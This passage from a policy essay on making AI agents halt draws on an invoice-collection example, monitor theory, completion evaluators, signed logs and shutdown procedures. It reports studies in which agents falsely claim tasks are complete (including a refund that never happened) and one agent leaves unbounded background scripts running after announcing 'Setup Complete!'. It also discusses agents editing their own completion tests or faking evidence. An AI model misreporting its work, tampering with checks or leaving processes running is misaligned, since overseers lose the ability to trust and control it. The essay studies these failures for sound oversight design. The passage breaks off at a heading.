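Models are also poor at finding such faults in logs afterwards. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways agents fail, including carrying on after the task is complete and stopping before it is. GPT-5.1, the best of the language models given logs of failed runs, attributed the failure correctly in only 18.15% of cases. The paper's own tool, which first turns the log into a structured graph, did better, but it still found the faulty step in only 28% to 54% of runs in the paper's new dataset.

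Some checks can run before the agent starts. An example rule from Kaptein and colleagues rejects any agent whose record lacks a purpose, a risk class or an owner. The same check could reject a declaration with no evaluator or no deadline. It couldn't reject "improve collections" entered as the end state, so either a person has to read the entry or the form has to require a number and a data source.

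### Safety and liveness

The reminder on day 43 is a breach that nothing the agent does later can undo. If the clause had promised only that 380 customers would settle eventually, an inspector still couldn't call it broken on day 300 with 150 settled, because another 230 might settle next year.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of these two kinds of requirement. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has finished repeats its last state forever. A property P is the set of runs that satisfy the requirement.

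A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ violates it, there is a point in the run after which no continuation can repair the damage. Writing σᵢ for the first i states of the run and β for a continuation,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

A liveness property requires that some good thing happens eventually. Every finite beginning α, however unpromising, has at least one continuation that satisfies it:

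$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

"No action after the count reaches 380" is a safety property, while "the count will reach 380" is a liveness property, provided enough customers could still pay. The paper gives termination, the requirement that a program eventually stops, as one example of liveness.

Many requirements combine a safety property, which an inspector could catch the agent breaking, with a liveness property, which no finite log can show to be broken. "The agent sends reminders until 380 invoices are settled" requires that the agent do nothing else before the invoices are settled, which is a safety property, and that they are eventually settled, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so someone drafting a law can in principle split any clause about an agent's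 run into these two parts.

Fifteen years later, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and can only stop the program. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It can't tell how a run will end, so it has no grounds for stopping one that might still turn out well, and stopping the run wouldn't produce the good result anyway. In Schneider's example of an online shop, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing at all.

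Schneider describes such monitors as small machines with states and permitted moves. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second does not permit sending. The invoice rule also needs two states. The machine starts in "open", where the agent may send reminders. When the count reaches 380, it switches to "closed", where the only permitted move is to write the report. If the agent attempts anything else, the monitor ends the run.

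The monitor must also be able to stop the agent, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Drafting the rule is difficult too because, as Schneider points out, a rule against sending works only if "send" covers every way of sending, and some of these may be deep in the system. The invoice agent might email a customer, post a note in a customer portal or ask a subagent to telephone. Clause 6 therefore refers to contacting a customer by any route.

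### What a deadline adds

Adding a deadline turns "380 customers will settle" into "380 customers will settle by day 60". That is a safety property, because once day 60 has passed with fewer than 380 settled, the violation can't be undone. A monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. Schneider noticed this problem in a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the last permitted step.

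In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this observation into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules. The first forbids anyone from logging in for three time units after a failed login. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can enforce this rule because it can block the next login. The second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. The monitor can't enforce this rule because it can only observe the time running out and record the violation.

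A monitor can observe but not cause a customer's payment, and it can block reminders. In the invoice rule, as in the login rule, an event that the monitor observes triggers a ban on actions that it controls.

| Requirement | When a breach becomes visible | Can a monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| 380 invoices settled eventually | Never | No |
| 380 invoices settled by day 60 | At the end of day 60 | No, it can only record it |
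| No action after the count reaches 380 | At the next action | Yes |
| No action after day 60 | At the next action | Yes |
| No more than 5,000 tool calls | At call 5,001 | Yes |

A legislature should therefore set a deadline for the agent to stop, not for it to succeed. A law that punished a deployer for reaching day 60 with 350 settled invoices would punish it for its customers' lack of money. It would also encourage the deployer to choose an easy target or to have the agent press customers harder in the final week. Clause 5 ends the run on day 60, and clause 6 requires a record and the transfer of open invoices to a person.

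### No general certificate in advance

No program that reads an agent's code and task can correctly predict for every agent whether it will finish, so a regulator can't rely on one to approve all agents before they run. Suppose such a program existed, called Certify. A programmer could then write an agent that runs Certify on its own code and task, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and stops at once if the answer is "doesn't finish". Certify would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

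Alan Turing used this argument in the 1930s to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Rice's theorem extends the result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues on this basis that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly capable AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time.

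The limit rules out a single procedure that works for all agents, but a regulator may still be able to certify a particular one. The regulator can also approve only agents built in a form it knows how to check and refuse the rest, including some that would have behaved well. For example, if an agent's harness ends the run after 5,000 tool calls and each call has a time limit, anyone who reads the loop can see that the agent will stop.

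The counter guarantees that the run will stop, but not that the job will be finished, because 380 customers may not have paid by then. No analysis of the invoice agent's code could determine whether they will, even without Turing's limit, because that depends on the customers' bank balances.

### AI that is built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) proposes making halting part of an AI system's design. It starts from the fact that a standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications on each input. A chatbot's reply also ends, because the software cuts it off at a maximum length if the model hasn't produced an end marker. An agent's outer loop removes this guarantee, because nothing in the model limits how many times the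 harness calls it.

One proposal is a global step counter, or a parameter inside the model that makes its output trivial after a certain number of steps. Either would drive the system into a small set of final states that it can't leave. Ideally, this set would be small enough for specialists to examine each state, perhaps 32 in all. For the invoice agent, "writing the report" and "idle" might be enough.

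They also propose a score that falls with time. With R(s) for the reward in state s and C(t) for a cost that grows with running time t, the score is

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

The paper presents two conditions as a way to guarantee halting: the cost must always rise, and after some time T it must exceed any possible reward. These conditions aren't sufficient. Suppose the largest reward is 100 and the cost rises from 101 towards 102 without ever reaching it. An agent that has earned nothing so far, and sees a small but constant chance of earning 100 tomorrow, always gains from another day. As with repeated checks of a finished task, only the cost of the next step affects the decision, and here that extra cost shrinks towards zero.

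The exponential cost that the paper suggests for practical use eventually works. If the cost is e^(0.1t), with t in days, and the largest reward is again 100, the cost first exceeds any reward on day 47, when it is about 110. An agent that has earned nothing by then has a score of −110. If it expects to earn the full reward the next day, it expects a score of 100 − 121.5 = −21.5, so it carries on. From day 69, each further day adds more than 100 to the cost, so no reward could justify continuing. The agent may therefore keep working for about three weeks after T.

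Even this calculation assumes that the agent maximises the score, which trained systems often don't. The counter works without that assumption, so lawmakers should prefer it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their paper rephrases established theorems and makes no empirical contribution. They also state that a system can halt without being aligned, that is, without doing what people intend. Halting only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, and the computation could still take far too long to carry out. Someone examining an agent with a counter could in theory go through every possible run, but 5,000 tool calls with several options at each would produce too many runs for anyone to check.

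### Which tasks have an end

The invoice clause suits a task with a natural finish. Other tasks need a different clause, and some don't suit a completion test.

| Kind of task | Example | A clause that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Move 12,000 customer records to a new database | Stop when all 12,000 match the originals, or after 10 days |
| Holds a quantity in a range | Keep 200 to 300 boxes of paper in stock | Below 200, order enough to reach 280, then do nothing until stock falls below 200 again; stop on 31 December |
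| Standing deployment | Handle bug reports as they arrive | Close each report when the fix passes its tests or a developer rejects it; take no new reports after 31 December unless a named person renews the deployment |
| Open-ended improvement | Make a website faster | Stop when 95% of pages load within a second, or after 200 attempts |

A task that holds a quantity in a range is never done, but the agent can have nothing to do for long periods. The clause should require it to take no action while the quantity is in range, which is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. The clause also needs a gap between the level that triggers an order and the level the order aims for. If both were 200 boxes, the agent would place an order whenever someone took one. A cap on each order would also help, because GPT-4o mini far overshot its targets when managing two quantities in the trials by Pihlakas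 and Kuriakose.

In a standing deployment, the completion test applies to individual items. Once the agent has closed a bug report, for example, it must leave that report alone, which prevents it from rewriting a working fix every night. For the deployment as a whole, the law can require only an expiry date, a named reviewer, and perhaps a specified event that would end the deployment's purpose, such as the withdrawal of the product.

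Completion tests are hardest to write for open-ended improvement. The usual remedy is to choose in advance a number at which the task ends, much as a clinical trial fixes its stopping rule before enrolling patients. If the deployer doesn't know what number is reasonable, the clause can instead end the run when progress slows, for example when ten successive attempts have together improved loading time by less than 1%. This works where gains shrink steadily but fails where progress comes in rare jumps, as in the search for a mathematical proof or a new drug, because ten failures in a row may be weak evidence about the eleventh attempt.

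For a search of this kind, any completion test other than "found it" would be arbitrary, and "found it" may never happen. The deployer should then declare a budget and call it a budget. A made-up threshold would be worse, because a report that the agent had "completed" its search for a drug would suggest that someone had found a good reason to stop.

### Two laws that define an end

Lawmakers dealt with the same drafting problem in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by using a standard. Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. It may store the data longer for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, with safeguards. The article sets no number of months. Under Recital 39, the organisation should set its own time limits for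 erasure or periodic review, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

A standard of this kind covers purposes that no legislature could list. A shop may need an address for a week, and a pension fund for fifty years. But the organisation first decides when its purpose is over, and an authority must later show that the decision was wrong. The authority's case is easiest to make when the organisation never made a decision. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million over an archive of tenants' data that had no function for deleting what the company no longer needed. The company contested the fine, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority can impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent breach.

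A duty to stop an agent when it is "no longer necessary" would have the same strengths and weaknesses. The authority could act quickly against a deployer that had built no way to end a run. It would have much more trouble proving that an invoice agent became unnecessary at 380 settled accounts rather than 395, unless the deployer had committed to a figure.

The US rule on dead satellites combines a flexible standard with a fixed deadline. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites because they use radio, set the rule in *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022). It covers satellites that end their mission in low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) or pass through it, and that will fall back into the atmosphere without steering. The operator must dispose of the satellite "as soon as practicable" after the mission ends, and within five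 years.

Until then the benchmark had been 25 years, a guideline that NASA first proposed in the 1990s and the FCC applied when granting licences. According to Astroscale, a debris-removal company, operators had designed their satellites around the maximum, which led to crowding at and below altitudes of about 600 to 650 kilometres. Another commenter pointed out that satellites below 650 kilometres would meet the 25-year limit without any effort, because the thin air there drags them down. The FCC had earlier worried that a time limit alone would give operators no reason to act sooner. A deployer with a 60-day limit and no completion test could likewise be expected to use all 60 days.

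The five-year limit was also disputed. NASA had estimated that the shorter limit would reduce debris by 10% over 200 years, a reduction it didn't consider statistically significant. Critics replied that NASA's simulation left out collisions at lower altitudes, where many commercial satellites fly, and the FCC sided with them. A legislature setting a maximum number of days for agents would have much less evidence than the FCC had.

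The five years start at the end of the mission. The operator has considerable control over that date because it decides when a satellite is no longer worth using, so it could postpone disposal by keeping an ageing satellite in nominal service. A deployer could prolong a run in the same way if the clause ended it "when the collection campaign is over". The count of 380 avoids this because the deployer can't move the end point by changing its mind.

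Nobody can yet tell how well the five-year limit works. According to the FCC, the rule took effect on 9 September 2024, so even a satellite whose mission ended that day has until September 2029. In October 2023, in a case under the older debris rules, Dish Network agreed to pay $150,000 because it had left a retired television satellite too low. Dish had told the FCC that it would raise the satellite about 300 kilometres above its working orbit, but it ran short of fuel and managed only about 122. The FCC didn't have to argue about what responsible disposal means, because Dish's own plan specified the height.

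The FCC has since gone further in asking for the plan first. DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) explains that an order adopted in July 2026 moves the agency's satellite rules from Part 25, which contained the five-year limit, to a new Part 100. An operator can now receive a licence before it has completed its disposal plan. But according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it can't launch or operate the satellites until the plan has been approved. A harness could apply a similar rule to agents with almost no extra work by blocking the first call to the model until the deployer has filled in all six parts of the clause.

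## Checking that the task is done

A harness can check that a deployer has named an evaluator, but not whether the evaluator's verdicts will be right. The agent will stop too early if the evaluator passes unfinished work, and may keep going after it should have stopped if the evaluator fails finished work. How often these errors happen depends largely on what information the evaluator has access to.

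### The agent's own account

The cheapest evaluator is the model that does the work. It has a record of its actions and tool results, but it often misjudges its progress. Wang and colleagues measured this on τ²-bench, a public test in which agents help simulated customers. They told each agent to end every message with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. A program determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated phone system, so a confident tone couldn't improve an agent's score.

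GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag in 91% to 99% of messages before they acted and in 87% to 89% once the task was complete, but in only 6% to 12% in between. Most of the wrong tags in the middle were for an earlier stage. Among the five models that did worst in the middle, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete. Four of the eleven models tested on the full set of telecom tasks almost never added a tag, so a harness that relied on tags would rarely have had one to read.

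Some newer models make the opposite mistake. GPT-6 Astra was right only 48% of the time after a task was complete, although it was right every time in the middle of a task once the researchers had removed formatting that their program couldn't read. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. Whenever these three models were wrong about a finished task, they reported that work remained. This may be partly because they used a different definition of "finished", since they made more of these mistakes before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved.

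An agent's report on the same task can also change with its setup. Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed for an unfinished step and told it that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. An invoice agent that passes disputed debts to a subagent might also wrongly count them as dealt with.

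*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents tell customers when they fail at a task. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card, but the database contains no refund. Among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, 36% ended with a false claim of this kind. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when a second party has access to the facts, although telecom was the only set of tasks of this type and Advani doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

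*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that collected 1,258 commands from eight blind people who used an agent for three weeks of ordinary work in Word, Excel and other desktop programs. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. Of the 431 it completed only partly, 76 (17.6%) involved a termination failure, meaning the agent stopped too early, carried on to no effect or kept repeating an action. The researchers reran the commands on four other models, and across all five models, 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%) involved a termination failure. Termination failures therefore occurred in at least 6% of all attempts.

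The study doesn't report how many of these failures were early stops and how many were late ones. In one late case, the agent created the new Excel sheet the user had asked for, didn't signal that it was done, and kept creating sheets. A script that counted the sheets would have ended the run after the first.

### A second model

A second model can check the work without having a stake in it, but if it reads only the transcript, it can use only what the agent wrote and looked up. Advani asked five models to judge 295 of the τ²-bench runs, using several prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, and giving that model the full specification of the task didn't help. The judges treated confident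 closing language as evidence that the work was done.

A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If an inspector could review only 10% of runs, choosing them with the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half the runs the classifier picked were false alarms, and rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. The classifier could help an inspector choose which runs to examine, but it is too unreliable to decide when an agent must halt.

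A judge that reads the work itself should do better than one that reads only the agent's description. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A program simulated whether visitors signed up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps, and counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of editing, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

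The judge in this experiment was a stronger model that read the complete files, every change and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions could put visitors off. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the files themselves showed whether the agent had succeeded, it accepted no false improvements.

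This was a small pilot with one agent and simulated visitors, and Park and Choi describe their paper as a preliminary draft. But the explanation is plausible, because even a careful reader can't tell from a web page how many people have signed up, or from 400 payment reminders how many customers have paid.

### Scripts, outside records and people

A script applies the same rule every time, regardless of tone, but its result is only as reliable as the data it reads. If the invoice script counted entries in a file that the agent keeps, its result would only repeat what the agent had recorded. Clause 2 of the invoice declaration therefore relies on the bank's statement.

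Park and Choi also tried an evaluator of this sort, which accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Sign-ups averaged 113 when the agent was told how many there were, and 110 when it was told only whether its change had been accepted. If the difference is similarly small elsewhere, a deployer can keep the evaluator's data from the agent with little loss in performance, which also makes the data harder to tamper with.

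Outside records can also be unreliable. A bank statement may arrive a day late, and the script may miss a payment if the customer leaves out the invoice number. A payment that has cleared may turn out a month later to be fraudulent.

A person can check almost anything, including things nobody thought to record, and can judge results that can't be measured with a number, such as whether a report answers its question. But people are slow, and they disagree. Four people judged the desktop tasks for Kodandaram and colleagues after performing each task themselves to establish which steps it needed. Their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves some cases in dispute. A firm wouldn't spend that much effort on a nightly check. The credit manager may also prefer the answer "not done", since every extra reminder might bring in money.

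### Stopping only with evidence

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, a method that combines the model's knowledge of its own work with the consistency of a script. To declare that it has finished, an agent must submit a certificate that an ordinary program can check against two documents. One is a contract, fixed before the run, which lists the answers required and the calculations allowed. The other is a ledger with a receipt for every tool call, recording what the agent requested, what came back and whether the call succeeded.

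Suppose the invoice agent claims that 380 invoices are settled. Its certificate would have to cite the receipts for, say, 350 bank payments and 30 signed plans. The program would then check it in four steps:

1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger by comparing digests, which are short codes computed from a text that change if anyone alters the text.
2. It confirms that the certificate gives every answer the contract requires and no forbidden extras.
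3. It looks up each receipt and confirms that the tool call succeeded and that the result concerns the right customers and dates.
4. It repeats the calculation from the receipts and compares the total with the agent's claim.

The agent may stop as "complete" only if every check succeeds. Otherwise the program returns "continue" with the reasons, so an agent that cited a payment from the wrong month could correct the citation.

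Liu first tried the method on fixed records of 36 tasks, planting eight different faults in each, one at a time, such as a missing answer or a receipt that didn't exist. The agent should have continued in all 288 cases. The new checker never let it stop, but an existing rule-based critic did in 252 cases. Liu acknowledges that this comparison favors the method, because the planted faults were the kinds that the checker looks for.

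A second study tested live agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 24 new tasks. The agents started each task from both a finished and an unfinished state, under each of four stopping policies, with three repetitions, for 576 runs in total. The main analysis left out two tasks that tested what happens when the method's assumptions fail. The controller in the table is the same critic plus one attempt to recover when the agent gets stuck.

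| Stopping policy | Premature stops in 66 unfinished starts | Completions with evidence in 132 runs | Finished tasks it failed to recognise, of 66 | Average decision turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The language model avoided many premature stops but failed to detect nearly a third of the finished tasks. Evidence-carrying termination made neither mistake. Its task completion rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the controller's (95% interval 0 to 9.1). This is good evidence that the stricter check doesn't reduce the number of tasks completed, which is what Liu set out to test, but only weak evidence that it increases the number.

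Even under the strict check, evidence-carrying termination, the agents completed only 31 of the 66 unfinished tasks, compared with 26 under the controller. These counts assume that all 66 runs that began with a finished task ended as completions. The other 35 unfinished tasks ended without a supported completion, on a budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls. In 18 runs the agent recovered from the fault, and 17 of those finished properly. A deployer using this method would still need a hard limit to stop runs that don't finish.

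On average, the method used 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. Writing a contract for each kind of task would probably cost a deployer far more.

The certificate shows that a claim follows from the recorded evidence, but the software that writes the receipts could produce a set that is consistent and false. The contract could also leave out something important. Liu's tasks were all synthetic questions with a definite answer, such as a total or a ranking. Collecting debts is a different kind of work, but whether it is finished also depends on a total, so the method should suit the invoice agent's stopping decision.

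### How small errors add up

An evaluator that rarely makes a mistake can still be likely to stop a long run too early, because it gets many chances. If it wrongly returns "done" with probability a at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of a premature stop within n checks of unfinished work is

$$P = 1-(1-a)^n$$

With a = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Checking less often or requiring two successive verdicts of "done" can reduce the risk, depending on the kind of error. A model that sometimes misreads a transcript may read it correctly the next night, but a script that counts some payments twice will do so every night. The table compares these two cases for a task that stays unfinished for 50 days. In the second case, 2% of runs have a faulty evaluator that always returns "done", and the other 98% have one that never wrongly returns "done".

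| Schedule | Premature stops if errors are independent | Premature stops if an error lasts the whole run | Extra delay once the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 64% | 2% | None |
| Every seventh day | 13% | 2% | Up to 6 days |
| Every day, two "done" verdicts in a row | 2% | 2% | At least 1 day |

Real evaluators probably fall between the two. Wang and colleagues found that models' mistakes about their own progress cluster within runs. For the three models with the sharpest drop in accuracy, every mid-task tag was wrong in 44% to 67% of the runs that had at least two. Asking one of these models twice would be much less useful than the formula suggests. The second verdict would be better based on a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of the script's count with the accountant's weekly reconciliation.

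Random errors in the other direction, where the evaluator fails finished work, matter much less. If this happens with probability b at each check, the agent goes through b/(1 − b) extra checks on average. At b = 20%, that is only a quarter of a check, which means a few wasted turns for a coding agent and rarely more than one needless night for the invoice agent. But if a faulty test always rejects the finished work, b is 1 and only the deadline ends the run.

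### Tests that reject correct work

Experience in programming suggests that faulty tests are common even when people take great care. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects, each with tests that decide whether a proposed fix works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing those with flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

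OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole set. But the flawed ones alone amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two other repairs that the original programmers had made at the same time.

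OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

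Some tests were also too lenient and let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An agent can therefore pass a test without doing the work in the way the test's author assumed.

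These rates don't carry over directly to completion tests. Most of the benchmark tests were first written to check one particular programmer's fix, and the models couldn't see them. A deployer that writes a test for its own task should have fewer mismatches, and counting invoices is simpler than judging code. But hardly any deployer will have three experts review its test.

The invoice script could easily have the same faults. It would be too narrow if it recognised a payment only when the customer quoted the invoice number exactly, and too wide if it also required the customer to have no other debts. It would be too lenient if it counted payment plans without checking who had signed them.

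A deployer can catch many such faults by testing the script on made-up cases before the agent starts, such as a payment in two instalments, a payment with no reference, and a plan with a missing signature. The deployer should also let a named person end the run when the script wrongly returns "not done". Letting anyone keep the agent running after the script returns "done" would defeat the purpose of the rule.

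### What a regulator could check

Before the run, a regulator could check that the declaration is complete and keep a digest of it and of the script, so that it can detect later changes to either. This wouldn't reveal whether the target is sensible or whether the script does what the declaration describes. Reading the script would help but might not be enough, since OpenAI's experts read their tests and still missed problems.

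After the run, the regulator could examine signed logs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes such a system for deciding whether an agent may take a risky action. Before an agent can release new software, for example, it must collect separate digitally signed statements from the testing service, the code reviewers' system and the security scanner. Each statement names the request and has an expiry time. A fixed rule then decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and a log records the decision. Every log entry includes a code computed from the earlier entries, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match.

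The same method could record why an agent stopped or continued. Each night the bank would sign a statement of which payments had cleared, and the document store would sign a list of completed plans. An inspector could later verify the signatures and apply the rule again to check the harness's decision. The deployer could still replace the entire log with a new, consistent one unless someone outside the firm held a copy of the latest code. Sending that code to the regulator every night would solve this at almost no cost.

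Signed logs would still miss a lot. As Salfeld-Nebgen points out, a signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and the facts may change between the check and the action. His system also covers only actions designated in advance. If a subagent phones customers through a service that nobody connected to the log, the log will omit those calls and show nothing wrong.

The regulator could also rerun completion tests on a random sample of past runs. If 5% of a large deployer's runs ended wrongly, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance. The sample should include runs that ended at the deadline, since some of those may have had a test that could never pass.

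But a faulty script rerun on the same evidence gives the same faulty answer, so the inspector would learn only whether the deployer had applied its test. For a few runs in the sample, the inspector should therefore ask the bank, or some of the customers, whether the invoices were paid.

All of these checks are less reliable if the agent can edit the test. An agent that changed "380" to "300" in the script would pass on the next count, and an inspector who reran the edited script would get the same result. Comparing the script's digest with the one in the declaration would expose the change, and keeping the script where the agent can't write would prevent it. An inspector can test that restriction directly. Park and Choi ran a similar test before every run by giving their agent the exact address of the evaluator's data and confirming that it couldn't get in.

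The evidence needs the same protection, but protecting it is harder because the agent's job is to produce some of it. The invoice agent offers customers payment plans, and if it could also file the signed copies, it could reach 380 by filing plans that nobody had signed. The signed copies should go straight from the customer to the document store, through a signing service that the agent can't use on a customer's behalf.

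## Making the agent halt

Once the nightly script has counted 380 settled invoices, the harness can stop calling the model. But the reminder for day 43 is still scheduled in the email service, and the subagent may still be negotiating with its slow payer in its own loop.

A complete halt covers everything the agent started, so the model's loop is only one of six things that have to end.

| What must end | In the invoice deployment | How an inspector could confirm it |
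|---|---|---|
| The model's loop | The agent that plans and writes reminders | The harness's log shows no call to the model after the closing report |
| Subagents | The one negotiating with a slow payer | The log shows an end time for each |
| Background processes | A script that watches the inbox for replies | The server's process list shows nothing that the agent started |
| Scheduled jobs | The reminder for day 43 and the agent's daily wake-up | The queues in the email service and the server's scheduler are empty |
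| Live credentials | Passwords and access keys for email and customer records | A test login with each one fails |
| Orders already sent to others | Twelve letters waiting at a printing firm | The printer confirms which letters it cancelled and which it had already posted |

The table includes credentials, even though they do nothing by themselves, because a forgotten process can still use them. Revoking them limits the damage if the rest of the list is incomplete.

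### Processes left running

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can leave processes running after ordinary requests. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own servers, email and chat accounts. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch the file in case it went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no condition for ending and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

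In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. The agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

These are case studies by people who were trying to cause failures, so they don't show how often agents leave processes running. Ash also ended one task properly. When a researcher asked it to keep checking for changed files until there were none, it waited about three minutes and stopped. But the two scripts suggest that an agent's own record may not be enough to verify a halt. Ash had reported success and moved on, and a log of calls to the model wouldn't have shown that the scripts were still running.

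### Closing down in order

Stopping everything at once can also do harm. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't specify what a safe state is. He also examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found none that fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

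For the invoice agent, an unsafe state could be a half-finished record. Suppose a customer has signed a plan for six instalments, and the agent has entered three of them in the ledger when the count reaches 380. If the harness cuts it off there, the accounts department may treat the other half of the debt as overdue. An orderly halt could go as follows:

1. The harness marks the deployment as closed. It refuses to start any new subagent or process, and blocks every tool call that isn't on a short closing list.
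2. The agent has five minutes to finish or undo any change to a record that it had already begun.
3. The harness ends the subagents and background scripts and deletes all scheduled messages and wake-ups.
4. The harness asks the printer to cancel the twelve letters and notes any that have already gone out.
5. The agent writes its report. The harness then ends the loop and revokes the credentials.
6. A separate program checks for anything still running, and checks again a day later in case a forgotten job wakes only once a day.

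The order matters. If the harness didn't block new work at the start, a subagent could launch another while the harness was still going through its list. If it revoked the email password too early, it might no longer be able to delete the reminder for day 43. The sequence begins with what Perez calls a soft stop, which reduces a system's permissions or its access to tools, and ends with a hard stop, which revokes its identity and authorisations.

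Clause 6 of the invoice declaration is slightly too strict for this, because it forbids any change to a record after the count. It needs an exception for changes the agent had already begun, but a narrow one, since an agent might otherwise regard one last email as tidying up. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard stop message with a suitable rule, under which the agent may take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state and may not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue. A customer who has agreed to a payment plan by email but hasn't received the form would therefore have to wait for a member of staff to send it.

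### Asking an agent to stop

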